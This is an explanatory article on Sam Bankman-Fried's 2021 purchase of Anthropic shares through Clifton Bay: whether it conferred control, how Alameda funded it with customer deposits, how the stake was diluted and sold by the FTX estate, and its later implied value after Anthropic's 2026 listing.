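When FTX failed in November 2022, some effective altruists asked whether it controlled Anthropic. Earlier that year, Anthropic had announced a $580 million Series B, its second large sale of shares, from a group of investors led by Bankman-Fried. It had not said what the whole company was worth, so the worry was understandable.

The $580 million would have bought more than half of Anthropic only if the company was worth less than $1.16 billion just after the investment. A press report put its value at about $4 billion, which would give all the Series B investors together 14.5 percent. Bankman-Fried's shares also had no votes. FTX therefore did not control Anthropic, and neither did the managers of the bankrupt companies after they took over the shares.

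Anthropic had some further protection as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may put a public mission ahead of shareholders' profits. Daniela Amodei has said this made it harder for shareholders to sue if the company did so.

The limits worked well against the danger they were designed for. Without them, a man accused of fraud could have sat on the board of a leading AI company, and a court-supervised sale might have decided who received his votes. Anthropic had also received the money by the time FTX collapsed, while many charities were still waiting for grants they never received.

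Non-voting shares do less to limit informal influence. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was about 70 percent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. A company that expects to need billions more has a strong incentive to keep such an investor happy, whether or not he can vote. There is no sign that Bankman-Fried used this influence, and he lost his fortune within about a year of the purchase. The limits also could not prevent the damage to Anthropic's reputation or help the FTX customers whose money was missing.

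It can be reasonable to accept an investor's money without trusting him with a vote. A director sees confidential plans and helps choose the chief executive, while a shareholder without votes can do little except wait and sell. If Amodei had heard only that Bankman-Fried was reckless and unpleasant to work with, taking his money without giving him a vote was a sensible response.

Limiting Bankman-Fried's power as an investor would not have addressed doubts about his honesty, because such limits protect the company that takes the money but not the people he may have taken it from. Amodei had left OpenAI because he thought good technical work could not make up for untrustworthy leaders. By that standard, a credible warning that Bankman-Fried deceived his colleagues should have led Anthropic to investigate him thoroughly before accepting his money, even if he would never attend a board meeting.

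## The purchase and the source of the money

When Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B on April 29, 2022, it described Sam Bankman-Fried, "CEO of FTX", as the lead investor. It also named Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement did not give the date of his purchase, the company that held his shares or the price. Most of those details came out only after FTX went bankrupt.

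### The date

In early February 2024 the FTX estate, the bankrupt companies under court-supervised management, asked a Delaware court for permission to sell the shares. According to a report on the motion by the crypto news site Unchained, the company Clifton Bay had paid $500 million for them in October 2021. The Block, another crypto news site, also dates the purchase to that month. The motion is better evidence than a reporter's recollection because the estate had taken over the buyer's records and was making a formal request to a judge.

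Some accounts nevertheless put the purchase in 2022. Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* dates it to April of that year, while Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* says 2021. The April date almost certainly comes from Anthropic's announcement of its Series B round. Startups often announce a round months after the main investor has paid, partly because smaller investors may still be joining. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was 86 percent of the round, so Anthropic had most of the money about six months before the announcement.

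### The other investors

Ellison and Singh together invested $50 million, according to Shopifreaks' *US Marshals sold the Anthropic stake* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report. That leaves about $30 million for Tallinn, McClave and the Center, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of new technology. All three had already invested in the Series A. Bankman-Fried and his two colleagues therefore supplied about 95 percent of the Series B. Without their money or a replacement for it, the round would have been much smaller than the Series A.

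Ellison and Singh held their shares personally, but it is doubtful that the money was theirs in the ordinary sense. John Ray, a restructuring specialist, took over the FTX companies on the day they filed for bankruptcy. Six days later, in his sworn *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022), he reported that Alameda Research Ltd had lent Singh $543 million, more than ten times what Singh and Ellison together invested in Anthropic. Ray did not say what Singh used the loan for, and the large loans he listed did not include one to Ellison.

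Both surrendered their Anthropic shares under their plea deals. This suggests prosecutors connected the shares with the fraud, although defendants sometimes give up property they bought honestly. The US Marshals Service sold the shares to existing Anthropic investors in 2025 at an undisclosed price. According to Shopifreaks, none of the proceeds had reached the FTX estate by the end of June 2026.

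### The legal buyer

Clifton Bay Investments was the legal buyer of the main stake, though news reports name FTX, Alameda or Bankman-Fried as the buyer. Unchained calls Clifton Bay an FTX subsidiary, but Ray placed it in a separate group of companies that made private investments. Bankman-Fried directly owned about 67 percent of Clifton Bay, and his co-founders Gary Wang and Singh held minority interests in the group.

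Sequoia and the other outside investors in FTX had bought shares in the exchange businesses and owned no part of Clifton Bay, so if Anthropic succeeded, the gain would go mainly to Bankman-Fried and his co-founders.

But Clifton Bay had almost no money of its own. Ray's declaration includes the company's balance sheet for September 30, 2022, about a year after the purchase.

| Clifton Bay Investments LLC | Amount |
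|---|---|
| Investments | $1,492.9 million |
| Cash | $0.2 million |
| All assets | $1,520.1 million |
| Owed to Alameda Research Ltd | $1,400.0 million |
| Owed to two other Alameda companies | $107.1 million |
| All debts | $1,519.3 million |

Clifton Bay's assets exceeded its debts by less than $1 million, and it owed about 99 percent of those debts to Alameda companies. The balance sheet does not list Anthropic separately, and Ray had no confidence in it because it was unaudited and Bankman-Fried's team had produced it. But even if the figures are only roughly right, Clifton Bay could not have found $500 million without Alameda, so it is fair to say that Alameda paid for the shares, even though another company owned them.

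### The price and the percentage

Clifton Bay received 44,539,240 Series B preferred shares, according to Huxiu. Dividing $500 million by that number gives about $11.23 per share.

The estate's later sales support the share count. Huxiu says the estate received about $1.336 billion in total, or $30 for each of the 44,539,240 shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* says funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million of them for just over $44 million, also about $30 each.

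The original percentage is less certain. Huxiu gives 13.56 percent, and Grigera Naón reports that The New York Times gives 13.5 percent. If $500 million bought 13.56 percent, the company was worth about $3.7 billion. At the $4 billion valuation that press reports often give, the same money would have bought 12.5 percent. The $4 billion figure may be rounded.

By January 2024 the stake had fallen to 7.84 percent, according to the estate's motion, although the estate had not yet sold any shares. It fell because of dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares to others and an existing investor's percentage shrinks. Someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10 percent, but only 5 percent after the company issues another 100. The table applies this to Anthropic, using the roughly $18 billion valuation the press reported in December 2023.

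| | October 2021 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 44.5 million | 44.5 million |
| Percentage of Anthropic | 13.56% | 7.84% |
| Total shares this implies | 328 million | 568 million |
| Approximate value of Anthropic | $3.7 billion | $18 billion |
| Approximate value of the stake | $500 million | $1.4 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic added about 240 million shares in a little over two years. The 2024 percentage is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares the company may still have to issue, such as those promised to employees. If the 13.56 percent figure excluded such shares, the real increase was smaller.

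Unchained reports that the estate wanted to sell quickly partly to avoid further dilution. But dilution alone does not make an investor poorer, because new shareholders bring in cash, and if they pay a fair price, each old share keeps its value. The percentage owned fell by 42 percent while the value of the stake nearly tripled.

### How customers' deposits reached Alameda

Alameda had money from its own trading, from outside lenders and from FTX's customers, who had not agreed to lend it anything. Their deposits reached Alameda in two main ways.

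Alameda got FTX customers' money partly through bank deposits. For a long time, customers depositing dollars at FTX sent them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's website showed the deposit in the customer's account, but Alameda had the dollars and could spend them.

The other was through FTX's software. Wang testified that the code allowed Alameda's FTX account to fall below zero, up to a limit that eventually reached $65 billion. FTX would close an ordinary customer's trades if losses used up their collateral, but Alameda could keep withdrawing more than it had, and the excess was other customers' money.

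Fortune (2023) reported Wang's testimony that Bankman-Fried at first intended Alameda to borrow only from FTX's trading revenue. By late 2019 or early 2020, that revenue no longer covered Alameda's losses, and Alameda began using customers' deposits. Its debt reached billions of dollars by mid-2022. Wang said the customers' money had gone to trading losses, venture investments and real estate, among other things. Alameda had therefore been using deposits for well over a year when Clifton Bay bought the Anthropic shares.

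Ellison testified about the months around the Anthropic purchase. In the summer of 2021, Bankman-Fried wanted to buy back FTX shares from Binance, a rival exchange and early investor in FTX. She said he authorized borrowing from FTX to complete the $2.1 billion deal, according to The Block's *Inside the trial*. By late 2021, she said, he was telling Alameda "to borrow as much money as we could". Around that time he also asked her whether he could commit billions more to venture investments, and she prepared a spreadsheet showing that this would make Alameda's position much riskier.

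This testimony concerns Alameda's venture investments as a whole. Prosecutors alleged specifically that the $500 million for Anthropic came from customers' funds, in an October 2023 court filing reported by the news site Forkast. They had a strong general case, but a payment from mixed funds is hard to trace. If an account holds $1 billion from lenders and $1 billion from customers, and its owner spends $500 million, nobody can say whose money the owner spent.

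Whether the money came from lenders or customers makes little difference to the customers. Alameda owed money to both groups, and it could not use what it had put into Anthropic to repay either. Ellison also testified that when lenders demanded their money back in mid-2022, Alameda repaid them with customers' deposits. So even if lenders' cash bought the shares in 2021, customers ended up bearing the cost. When they asked for their money back, it was tied up in shares of a private company that Alameda could not sell quickly.

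### The dispute at the trial

By the time Bankman-Fried went on trial in October 2023, Anthropic was worth much more than when he had invested. Amazon had announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that the jury should hear about the gain because the prosecution was presenting Alameda's venture investments as reckless and unprofitable.

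Prosecutors replied that the gain was irrelevant. According to Blockworks' *Could FTX’s Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?*, they argued that even if Bankman-Fried had invested stolen money believing he would earn enough to repay it, that belief would be no defense. Similarly, a cashier who takes $1,000 from the till to bet on a horse has stolen it, even if the horse wins.

The defense had a reasonable point about recklessness. If prosecutors tell a jury that a defendant gambled wildly, it seems fair to let the jury hear about a bet that paid off. But Anthropic's value rose largely after the purchase, so the gain is weak evidence of how careful Bankman-Fried was in 2021. It also doesn't show that customers had allowed him to use their deposits, which was much more important to the charges.

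Judge Lewis Kaplan granted the prosecution's motion to stop the defense from bringing up the investment on the second day of Ellison's testimony, after the jury had gone home, according to Blockworks' *Thai sex workers, Chinese bribes, and Signal messages*. He did allow discussion of charitable donations that Bankman-Fried had allegedly made with customers' money, CryptoSlate's *SBF Trial* reported. When he sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, Kaplan said that a thief who wins in Las Vegas with stolen money does not earn a shorter sentence by paying it back from the winnings.

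Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing among other things that the judge had wrongly kept out evidence that FTX could repay its customers. In November 2026 he was still serving his 25-year sentence, according to Grigera Naón.

### The sales and the later value

Judge John Dorsey of the bankruptcy court approved the estate's request in February 2024. The estate arranged to sell most of the shares for $884 million in March and sold the rest later that year for about $452 million. The total of about $1.34 billion was nearly 2.7 times what Clifton Bay had paid. Grigera Naón says that Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent the whole $1.34 billion, but the same article names other buyers. According to Blockworks, the court filing on the March sale lists Jane Street as buying nearly $100 million of the shares and a company linked to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala as buying nearly $500 million.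 Even if Jane Street had bought everything in the later sale, it would have spent only about $550 million in total.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at $97.17. Anthropic had split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on September 17, according to *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, so the 44.5 million shares in the original stake correspond to about 445 million. They would have been worth $43.3 billion at the first day's close, a figure also given in Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). By November 24 the price had fallen to $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which would make the same shares worth about $36.5 billion.
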